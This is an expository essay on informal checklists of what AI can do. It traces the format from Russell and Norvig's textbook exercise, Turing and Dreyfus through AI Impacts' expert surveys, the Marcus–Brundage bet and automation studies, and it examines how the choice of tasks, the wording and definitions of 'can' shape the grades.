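# Informal checklists of what AI can do, and what their grades conceal

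## What a capability checklist is and where the format came from

A capability checklist is a list of tasks, each marked as something that artificial intelligence (AI) can do, can partly do or cannot do. Many students first meet the format in an exercise from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. Russell and Norvig tell students to search the AI literature and find out whether certain tasks "can currently be solved by computers". The version now in aimacode, the book's online repository, lists eleven tasks: playing a decent game of table tennis, playing bridge at a competitive level, driving in the centre of Cairo, driving in the Californian desert city of Victorville, buying a week's groceries at the market, buying them on the Web, proving new theorems, writing an intentionally funny story, giving legal advice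 in a special field, interpreting from spoken English into spoken Swedish, and performing complex surgery. For the tasks that computers cannot yet do, students then look up the difficulties and predict when, if ever, somebody will overcome them.

An *item* is a task in its exact wording, and its *grade* is the mark it receives. The *grader* is whoever or whatever gives that mark. In this exercise the grader is a student, but elsewhere it is an expert panel, a test program or another AI model. The *setting* is the conditions in which the system attempts the task, including the place, the inputs and tools, the time allowed and the people present.

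The list has two pairs of tasks that differ almost only in setting. Buying groceries on the Web takes a browser and a means of payment, while buying them at the market takes a body that can get there and pick out the tomatoes. Driving in Cairo and driving in Victorville call for the same skill in very different traffic. A single yes for "shopping" or "driving" would hide these differences.

The Victorville item was added after the textbook's second edition (2003), which had ten items and mentioned driving only in Cairo. It was probably added because DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a race for driverless cars in mock city traffic in Victorville in November 2007. The list has hardly changed since. Goldwasser (2010), in *Assignment 01*, for a course at Saint Louis University, set the same eleven items that are online today. Volunteers now maintain the online collection and,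 according to the page for AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 1.18*, anyone can add to it. Because the question contains the word "currently", the right answers keep changing while the wording stays the same.

### What lecturers did with the list

Goldwasser gave the exercise 22 of the assignment's 50 points and asked for citations, so the students' evidence presumably counted as much as their verdicts. Other lecturers changed the question. At Freiburg, Nebel, Burgard and colleagues (2007), in *Exercise Sheet 1*, asked "to what extent" computers could play Go, interpret from English into German, play table tennis, and steer a vehicle such as a Jeep through 200 kilometres of desert. Students wrote two or three sentences on each. At Basel, Helmert, Keller and Eriksson (2020), in a sheet also titled *Exercise Sheet 1*, used nearly the same phrase to ask about understanding natural language, solving a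 Sudoku, driving a car and playing the video game StarCraft II. They asked for one sentence on how computers compared with humans, and for the type of AI system that could do the task.

Asking "to what extent" instead of "whether" lets students describe partial ability. Go programs existed in 2007, for example, but they were no match for strong human players. A student who has to answer yes or no must decide whether weak play counts as playing, and the answer won't show how they decided. Three sentences are enough to describe the play, but nobody can add up twenty such descriptions or see at a glance how they differ from last year's. The Basel version also doesn't specify which humans it means by "relative to humans". A Sudoku program that is faster than most newspaper readers might not be faster than a champion.

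Lecturers turned the exercise into a quiz. In 2021, Russell and Song showed students in *CS 188*, Berkeley's introductory AI course, twelve items under the question "Which of the following can be done at present?" The driving item was now set on Telegraph Avenue and the shopping item at Berkeley Bowl, a local supermarket. Northern Arizona University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had a similar slide with fourteen items, including rush-hour driving in downtown Phoenix, beating world champions at Go, and unloading any dishwasher. The lecturer gave table tennis a mixed verdict, saying that no robot could really beat Timo Boll, the German professional, but that robots could play "decent parlor ping-pong".

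For the item on writing an intentionally funny story, both sets of slides gave examples of unintentionally funny ones. In one, a crow sitting in a tree with a piece of cheese notices the cheese, becomes hungry and swallows it. A fox then walks over to the crow, and the story ends. A program called Tale-Spin produced the story, which Russell and Song dated to 1984. The example was no doubt included for a laugh, but it was also 37-year-old evidence for a grade given to AI in 2021.

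Small edits can also damage an item. In *Group Discussion* (2021), an exercise for COMP3411/COMP9814 at the University of New South Wales, students chose one task, searched the Web and decided whether AI could "presently solve" it. One task was playing games "such as Chess, Go, Bridge or Poker". If programs excel at three of these games and struggle at the fourth, the item has no correct grade.

A class can also survey the field without a checklist. For *Assignment 1* (1999), students at the University of British Columbia picked two AI applications, "not classes of applications, but specific programs", and described what each one did. Students who start with programs can be fairly sure that what they describe exists, but they will miss any task for which nobody has written a program. The main attraction of a checklist is that it has room for such tasks.

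### Lists of things machines would never do

The format is older than the name "artificial intelligence", which dates from the mid-1950s. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed sixteen things that people said no machine would ever do, in effect a checklist with every item graded "never". The items included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing "something really new".

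Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these verdicts, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and had very little memory. He also discussed several items separately. He thought a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream might be possible, but that any attempt to build one would be idiotic. For "make mistakes", he distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine in perfect order produces a false statement. If "machine" means the mathematical idealisation, errors of functioning are impossible by definition, but any machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion. People who disagree about whether a machine can make mistakes may therefore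 disagree only about what the item means, and not about machines.

Turing assembled his list to refute it, whereas the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus meant to defend his. Dreyfus's list grew out of "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report he wrote in 1964 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND released the report the following year over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the field whose work it attacked. The book that followed, Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), contains two grading exercises, one of which has held up much better than the other.

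In 1957 Simon forecast, among other things, that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Fourteen years later Dreyfus checked these two forecasts against the record. The chess program of Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A later program, MacHack, beat Dreyfus, "a rank amateur" by his own account, and won a few tournament games, but he still rated the computer "at best a class C amateur". The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had praised another program for finding a new proof in geometry that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the elementary one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that the proof went back to Pappus, around the year 300. He graded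 both forecasts as failures, which was right for a deadline of 1967. The chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The second exercise is a table that sorts intelligent activities into four areas. Dreyfus judged simple association, such as word-by-word translation from a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses, fit for programming. He called complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go, "only partially programmable". The last area held riddles, translation that depends on understanding words in context, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns. He called it "totally intractable" and entered "None" in the row for the kind of program that would serve. The table therefore has three grades: programmable, partially programmable and intractable.

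These grades came from Dreyfus's theory that activities in the last area depend on meanings and situations nobody has made explicit, and that a digital computer can work only with what somebody has made explicit. Programs have since overtaken the best human players at both chess and Go, and ordinary software translates in context and recognises distorted patterns. These results count against his column, which was about what digital computers could be programmed to do, though a defender can fairly reply that the research he was criticising relied on rules written by people, whereas this software learns from examples. Even at the time, Seymour Papert, a leader of the robot project at MIT, complained that Dreyfus, in his earlier work, "classifies as impossible programs a beginner could write" (the essay is online as Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*). A checklist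 can make a task no program has done look the same as a task no program could do, and Dreyfus was good at identifying the first kind but bad at identifying the second.

Russell and Norvig asked which tasks AI can do now and published their answers in a separate book for teachers, the *Instructor's Manual* (Russell and Norvig, 2010). Later lists included dates again. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each task on a list. Since 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own dated predictions in a yearly scorecard, and other people have bet on whether AI would complete lists of tasks by a deadline.

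The format has also reached the general public. AI Digest's *AI Can or Can't* (August 2024) is an online quiz that lets readers check whether they are "up to speed" on language models. Its challenges cover building websites, riddles that misfire, and the models' self-knowledge. AI Digest now warns on the front page that capabilities "have continued to advance rapidly" since the quiz was made, and directs readers to a different interactive page for the latest ones.

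### Checklists and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for turning each system's answers into a number. A checklist item is only a phrase, such as "driving in the center of Cairo", which covers an unlimited number of journeys, and a person has to decide what would satisfy it.

The textbook presents the two approaches almost side by side. A neighbouring exercise on aimacode has students investigate contests built around "a standard task", such as the DARPA Grand Challenge for robotic cars and the RoboCup league for robot footballers. Students describe the progress in five of these contests and consider whether the contests hurt the field by drawing energy away from new ideas. Benchmarks raise the same worry because researchers can see the test and work towards it, while it is harder to tune a system to a phrase in a checklist.

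Table tennis illustrates the difference. At Google DeepMind, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) built a robot that played 29 matches against people of widely varying skill. According to Human Progress' *DeepMind Develops a Robot That Can Play Amateur Level Ping Pong*, it beat all the beginners, won just over half of its matches against intermediate players, and beat none of the highly skilled. These results are close to what a benchmark provides, and another team could repeat the procedure and compare. But they don't settle the textbook item, which is whether a robot can play a "decent" game. A beginner would grade the robot "yes", a strong club player would probably grade it "no", and someone else might require a win over Timo Boll. They could all agree on the match results and still disagree about the grade, because they have different standards for "decent".

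Some items are almost benchmarks already. A completed Sudoku grid is either right or wrong, so two graders with the same hundred grids would hardly ever differ. "Understanding natural language", on the same Basel sheet, has no such rule for grading it. Because the format allows items this loosely defined, people can include surgery, legal advice or a trip to the market long before anyone has devised a fair test for them, and many tasks will never have one.

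How much vague wording matters depends on who is using the checklist. For a lecturer it is almost an advantage, because arguing over the word "decent" teaches students something about the task. Forecasters need to know which event they are predicting a date for. Dreyfus was able to settle a dispute with Simon's predictions only because "world's chess champion" and "within ten years" were hard to reinterpret, and two people betting on an outcome need wording at least as precise. The stakes are even higher in policy, where several AI developers have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company often grades its own model, and that grade determines what it must do next.

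Each grade on these lists depends on a series of choices. Someone picks the tasks, decides what "can" means, and sets the grading scale. A grader then applies the scale, using evidence about how often the system succeeded and in what setting. People can count the finished tasks or regrade an old list only after that. All of this affects how to word a task so that a stranger can check its grade, and how far to rely on the grades.

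## How the tasks are chosen

A checklist has to leave out most of what people do, and how capable AI looks depends on which tasks the author includes. Authors have mostly taken tasks from the edge of current research, a sceptic's challenges, or official inventories of work.

### Tasks just out of reach

In March 2016, Grace (2016) asked readers of AI Impacts, a research project she leads on the future of AI, to suggest concrete tasks that "AI can't do yet" but might be able to do before it surpasses humans at everything. She and her colleagues were preparing a survey in which AI researchers would forecast when AI could do each task.

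Grace wanted the list to include tasks from across the subfields of AI, ranging from the nearly possible to the really hard. She wanted each task to be fairly close to some narrow AI project, so that it would be easier to think about. She also wanted the tasks to relate to specific technical problems, such as learning from a single example, and to large changes in the world, such as the replacement of all drivers.

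Grace compared two contests to explain why she wanted tasks close to existing projects. Winning a 5 km race on two legs was a good item because people were already building robots that walk and run. Winning an interpretive dance-off was "less good for our purposes" because it would take a broader mixture of skills. One reader asked whether the dance-off was a worse item simply because it was harder. Difficulty can't have been the whole reason, since Grace wanted hard tasks too. An expert on walking robots can at least estimate how much faster the robots need to get, but a dance-off also depends on choreography and the judges' taste, and few experts know about all of these. Unfortunately, a lot of ordinary work also requires a broad mixture of skills.

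Tasks also drop off such a list as soon as AI can do them. Grace's example was beating a leading Go player in a five-game match, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had done earlier that month against Lee Sedol.

She offered thirteen tasks to start with. All thirteen have a recognisable counterpart among the 32 in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The final version of the questionnaire, which is online as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, carries the date 17 May, so Grace and her colleagues had about seven weeks to revise the wording. They changed some items a good deal:

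| Grace's call, March 2016 | The survey, May 2016 |
|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in various accents in a quiet place | Do so in a noisy place |
| Recognise a new object after about ten examples | Do so after one example |
| Prove theorems fit for a mathematics journal | Prove theorems fit for a top journal, and think of the theorems too |
| Win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates |
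| Answer tech support questions as well as people do | Provide phone banking as well as people do, without annoying customers more |

The first three changes made the tasks harder, perhaps because the easier versions looked too close to being done. A forecast for transcription in a quiet room would have been of little use for judging the item that respondents saw.

The finished list fits some of Grace's aims better than others. Seven of the 32 items cite research papers or a contest, which shows how close they are to existing projects. One item is to play new levels of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, better than the best humans. It is presumably there because an AI conference already ran a competition in the game. Eight items, including that one, are about games. Three need a robot body: folding laundry, running the race and assembling LEGO. Only the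 phone banking item involves dealing with a customer. Driving, Grace's own example of a task that would change the world, isn't among the 32, although truck driver appears in a separate question about occupations.

Readers of the call had suggested messier tasks, such as calming an irate customer, giving talk therapy to someone with mild depression, knowing when a white lie is acceptable, and cooking a menu from any of twenty cuisines as well as a professional chef. The survey included none of these, but it has close equivalents of three other reader suggestions: writing a bestselling novel, producing a recording that passes for a voice actor's, and discovering physical laws from observation. There may have been good reasons to leave out each of the messier tasks, but tasks like these also take more words to define and are harder to check, so they tend to be passed over for ones that are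 easy to describe. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a calmed customer, for example, and the reader who proposed talk therapy admitted that it would be "ethically challenging to test".

Benchmark scores are the easiest items to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. The first half of the survey covered scores on five benchmarks related to AI research and development. The median forecast for one of them, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems called RE-Bench, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Nobody could compare a forecast about calming customers with the outcome so precisely. That is a reason to use benchmarks, but it can also lead to a list with a lot about programming and very little about customers.

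Grace wanted a wide range of difficulty but only partly got it. Among the researchers who answered in years, the median respondent expected an even chance of success within ten years on 28 of the 32 tasks. The four exceptions were translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document (20 years), writing a bestselling novel or story (30), matching the best Putnam entrants (35) and proving publishable theorems (50). Grace and her colleagues couldn't have known the forecasts when they chose the tasks. Still, it is hard to write a very difficult task that is also close to a project somebody is already working on.

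### What happens when the list gets old

A list of tasks at the edge of what AI can do goes out of date as AI improves. The organisers can replace tasks to keep the list near that edge, or leave it unchanged so that people can compare forecasts from different years. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept all 32 existing tasks, with minor edits, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them, and added seven.

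Because the old items were kept, researchers in October 2023 were still estimating how long it would be before AI could write readable Python code for a simple sorting algorithm, although ChatGPT had been writing such code for almost a year. Under the item's wording, the system gets only a specification and some examples, so a strict reader could dispute whether ChatGPT's code counted.

The new tasks were to install the electrical wiring in a new home, build a website that takes payments, find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software, improve an existing language model by further training, replicate a machine-learning study, carry out and write up a new one, and solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. The AI must do each one without further human input, a condition that hardly any of the 2016 items specify. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress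 in AI* (2023), the team refined its new questions in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. That should remove a lot of ambiguity, but it also favours tasks that computer scientists can easily picture, and three of the seven are machine-learning research.

The added tasks extended the far end of the list. Grace and colleagues name six tasks that respondents expected to be more than ten years away, and four of them are new. Respondents put solving a mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems furthest away, at 27 years.

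AI Impacts ran one later round, in 2024, and has published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that the questions have been almost identical every time, apart from small edits and additions. Another team reworded many of the questions in 2019, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that much of that team's data is not directly comparable with the other rounds as a result. Even a clear improvement in wording can make it impossible to tell whether experts have changed their minds or are answering a different question.

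### A sceptic's challenges

Dreyfus picked his own examples of what computers couldn't do. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who is sceptical of generative AI, has published similar challenges. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on ten of them, and they give the terms in their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

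The tasks come from two sets of examples that Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024. Marcus and Brundage describe four of them as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. They don't label the individual tasks, but the list seems to run in that order:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries, and learn a new video game.
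- **Experts:** write legal briefs, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

This mixture matters because the threshold is eight. An AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the last four. If eight of the ten tasks had been for ordinary adults, an AI could have reached the threshold without writing anything of Pulitzer or Oscar calibre. One reader commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries would each show "substantially MORE capability" than artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the breadth of human ability. Some of the easier tasks are also harder than their group suggests. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the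 obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, which is more than most ordinary adults could manage.

The list also reflects AI's weaknesses at the time. The AI must summarise the film without making anything up, write the biographies without obvious hallucinations, write the briefs without inventing cases, and produce code with no bugs. Invented facts were the best-known weakness of language models in 2023 and 2024, and a critic is more likely to write challenges about weaknesses he can see than about failures nobody has come across yet.

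There is a good argument for letting a sceptic choose the tasks. Someone who expects rapid progress could fill a list with tasks that AI is about to master, and we would learn little from its success. Success on Marcus's tasks would be more impressive because he picked them as things AI was bad at. Failure is harder to interpret, since a sceptic can always find tasks that almost no human can do either. Having both sides agree on the list gives some protection against this.

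Having to agree on a list can also narrow it. Marcus's earlier challenges included physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. He and Brundage left these out because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. Those are fair reasons for a bet. But they also agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "General" in AGI, which is a lot to conclude from a list with no physical tasks.

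They did address another aspect of generality by ruling out ten completely separate systems, each built for one task, though they allowed some tailoring. A commenter on Grace's 2016 call had raised the same issue, and suggested asking experts when one system would be able to do tasks A, B and C together, as well as when AI would be able to do each of them. A single system that could both describe a YouTube video and summarise the themes of a song, two of the commenter's examples, might arrive later than two systems that did one each. If combining abilities is itself an important part of progress, a checklist that accepts a different system for every item will miss it, even if every grade is right.

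### Inventories of work

Grace's team and Marcus picked tasks because they were interesting, so their lists were never a sample of the work people do. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Such an inventory includes many tasks that nobody would think to propose as a challenge, and it lets researchers say what share of the work they have covered.

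The best-known study of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these labels and on O*NET's ratings of how much each occupation needs skills such as manual dexterity or persuasion. They then used the model to calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations, and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk. Frey and Osborne had labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. This was a sensible way to avoid bad labels, but the model therefore learned from the clear cases and graded most of the doubtful ones by extrapolation.

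In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and concluded that about 9% of jobs in the United States were automatable, the same as the average across 21 OECD countries.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues graded the individual O*NET tasks instead. Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. They graded each task as not exposed, exposed to the language model alone, or exposed only with further software built on top of the model. The researchers estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. These figures are not shares of work that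 AI can do by itself, because a task counts as exposed even if a person still does it, as when a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time with AI's help.

All three studies relied on judgements about what machines could do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead turned O*NET tasks into realistic assignments, gave them to more than 40 language models, and asked people with experience of the job to rate the answers. Their preliminary results come from more than 17,000 ratings on over 3,000 tasks. An answer counts as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

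Before any of this, the researchers asked GPT-4 which tasks were worth including, and kept only those on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This removed 6% of the tasks in computing and mathematics and 82% of those in construction and extraction. Excluding manual tasks is reasonable, but it distorts comparisons between job families. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest average success rate, at 73%, and legal work has the lowest, at 47%. These rates don't show that AI is better at fixing machines than at law, because the screening removed 71% of the repair tasks and only 15% of the legal ones. If we crudely count every removed task as a failure, repair falls to about 21% and legal work to about 40%.

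Mertens and colleagues say they left out purely physical work, and they warn that their findings don't translate directly into shares of jobs automated. Using GPT-4 to screen out hopeless tasks is a further problem, since the models they tested included much newer ones, such as GPT-5. Any task that GPT-4 wrongly screened out was never tested on GPT-5.

### Jobs, tasks and steps

Suppose a job consists of nine tasks that AI can do and one that it can't. Grading the whole job gives a single no, while grading each task gives nine yeses and one no. AI might therefore look more capable when the items are smaller.

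The expert surveys fit this pattern. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years for tasks and within 90 years for occupations. When asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answers were 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, a thousandfold difference. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

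These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could seemingly also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the respondents who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made them more cautious. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to both questions into a single forecast, which may be an average of answers about different things.

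The economists' results go the other way. Frey and Osborne graded occupations and got 47%, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within jobs and got 9%. The example of the ten tasks doesn't apply here, because Arntz and her colleagues were still counting jobs. They used the tasks to find out whether each job contained work that would be hard to automate, and most did. Frey and Osborne had given one label to everybody with the same job title, including people who spent much of the day on such work. In both cases, people may expect less automation when they have the details of actual jobs in front of them. This is only a guess, and the surveys weren't designed to test it.

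A task and an occupation can have similar names. In its write-up of the 2016 results, AI Impacts warns readers not to compare "math research", a narrow task on the list, with "AI researcher", an occupation. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians supervise students and decide which problems are worth working on, so a forecast for "math researcher" ought to be later than one for proving theorems.

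The same choice comes up within a task, because "write a legal brief" can be one item or a series of steps, from finding the cases to checking the citations. Mertens and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much this matters. In their data, the success rate falls only from about 60% to about 52% when a task takes people ten times as long. In roughly three quarters of the job families, they found no statistically significant relationship between length and success. They contrast this with an earlier study of 170 research and software tasks, in which success fell much more steeply as tasks got longer. The short tasks in Mertens and colleagues' data are separate assignments, not steps of the long ones, so these figures don't show what would happen if the legal brief were split into steps. They do suggest that the effect of length depends on the kind of work, so a list made up mostly of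 programming tasks could give a misleading idea of it.

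## What it means to say that AI can do a task

Someone who says that AI can do a task may mean any of four things:

- Some system has done it at least once. This is a *demonstration*.
- A capable developer could get AI to do it within stated limits of time and money, whether or not anyone has. The task is *feasible*.
- A particular system would do it if somebody asked in the right way. The task is among that system's *capabilities*.
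- People can use a product that does it today. The ability is *available*.

These differed in the case of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems with full proofs. On 19 July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems. In his post, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei said the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with no tools and no internet. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday.

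So the task had been demonstrated and was clearly feasible, at least for a very rich lab, but the public couldn't use either system. Wei said OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad*. Google soon offered a version of its system, Deep Think, to subscribers paying $249.99 a month. VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly* reports that this version was faster but less powerful, at bronze level, and that Google gave the full model only to a group of mathematicians. Two graders who both had their facts right could therefore have disagreed that August about whether to mark "win a gold medal at the IMO" yes or no.

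The name "Deep Think" was confusing because it referred to more than one model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out that the public Deep Think was not the model that won gold, and that in Google's app it could run code and search the web. The public model was weaker than the gold-winning one, but it had tools that contestants did not.

Capability is the hardest of the four to settle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary public model, did badly on the same six problems when one group of researchers tested it, but reached gold standard when another group used a more elaborate procedure.

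### Definitions of "feasible"

The textbook exercise doesn't specify which kind of "can" applies. For the 32 tasks listed in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts told respondents that a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the field could get it working within a year, whether or not any lab would want to.

This definition limits cost only to what such a lab can afford, whereas the survey's questions about occupations required machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. A robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee could therefore make the laundry item feasible even if no shop would pay its price, without bringing the employee's occupation any closer to automation.

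A task counts as feasible if a leading lab could do it with a year's work, so a task that becomes feasible in June 2026 might not be demonstrated until June 2027, or never, if no lab cares about it. The lack of a demonstration therefore isn't enough to show that an old forecast was wrong. Someone checking the forecast would also have to argue that no leading lab could have managed the task in that time.

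Marcus and Brundage set a much tighter budget for their bet on ten tasks. They ask whether each task will be technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, "say" a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A lab that put fifty people on a single task for a year would spend about 2,500 person-weeks. The budget in the bet presumably covers adapting an existing system, since training a leading model from scratch costs far more than a million dollars. That reading fits their rule against using ten completely separate systems, whereas a lab could satisfy the survey's definition with 32 unrelated programs.

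Like the survey, the bet allows for tasks that nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage don't want a task to fail merely because it lacks commercial potential and no system has addressed it. This is fair, but it makes judging harder. If somebody has built a system that masters new video games, the judges can watch it play. Otherwise, they must estimate what developers would have achieved with ten person-weeks of work, such as five people working for two weeks, so their grade is partly a forecast. Marcus and Brundage give them broad discretion, perhaps months to decide, and permission to consult whomever they like.

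### Capability as success when a model "tries"

A claim about one model needs a different kind of definition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They illustrate this with the question of whether a person can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

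To test Kevin, we need *queries* and a *success condition*. The queries are the individual vases, and Kevin succeeds on a vase if his verdict matches what we already know about it. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. The queries also have to match the claim being tested. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

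We also need to specify the *background conditions*. For Kevin, these include the lighting, the time he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, they include the prompt, which turns the query into text such as "What is 23 + 34?", and the settings that control how the software picks each word of the answer. A clumsy prompt can make a model perform badly without removing the capability, just as dim lighting doesn't remove Kevin's ability to spot forgeries. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners therefore work on the rule that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions.

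They reject this rule because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Kevin could also get every vase right by memorising them, or by picking out the shabbiest ones if those happened to be the forgeries.

This is why they bring in trying. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. This doesn't mean that the model has a will. They suggest a test with two parts. The output should change when we change the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" shouldn't. The model told to say 57 fails the first part. A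 model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but it fails the second part, because its answer will probably change when we reword the question. An attempt doesn't have to be correct, so a model that answers 56 may still have been trying to add.

To evaluate a model, researchers run many queries under several sets of background conditions and discard the outputs that weren't attempts at the task. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model is given 100 sums and gets 57 right and 3 wrong, while its other 40 answers are refusals or poems. Its raw score is 57%, but it succeeded on 57 of its 60 attempts, or 95%.

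Harding and Sharadin define a general ability, as in "Jian can hit a home run", which differs from the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. They also allow for abilities that hold only in a particular setting. If Kevin has memorised every vase an auctioneer will show him, he can do the auctioneer's job without being able to detect forgeries in general. Conversely, if a company puts a perfect filter on a model's harmful outputs, the model keeps its general ability to produce them, but the product lacks that ability.

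### Where the model ends and its tools begin

That last example depends on counting the filter as separate from the model. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. They treat everything around this function as background conditions, including the prompt, the filters and any external tools.

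Harding and Sharadin would say that developers who chain many calls to a model together in complex ways have created a new model. They admit that what counts as part of a model is largely a matter of convention, and they offer a rule of thumb for other cases. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. A grader who always tests a chatbot with web search switched on can reasonably treat search as part of the system. If search is sometimes off, the grader should specify which version the grade applies to.

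What people can do *with* a model is a separate matter, which they leave for another paper. A model that can't write working malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. For a company worried about misuse, the claim about the programmer may matter more.

### Objections and other definitions

Harding and Sharadin themselves discuss a difficult case. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how well it performs when it does, which is why cleverly worded prompts can still extract harmful text. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed *if* it tried.

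Philosophers have raised the same objection to similar accounts of human ability since the 1960s. Under a repair that Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017, a person can do something only if some action practically available to them would lead to success if they tried it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. The model that never attempts hate speech would then lack the ability, as it should. Kittle's *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023) criticizes the repair, offering a new account of why the original objection is so powerful.

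The test for trying has practical problems too. It needs both changes to the input that matter and changes that don't, but in translation, for example, almost any change to the text matters. It may also overstate what weak models can do. A model asked to multiply two numbers that are much too long for it might give one wrong answer when the question uses "times" and a different one when it uses "multiplied by". According to the test, neither answer was an attempt, so researchers would discard two failures and the model's success rate would go up. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries, which helps, but researchers still have to distinguish a bad attempt from no attempt.

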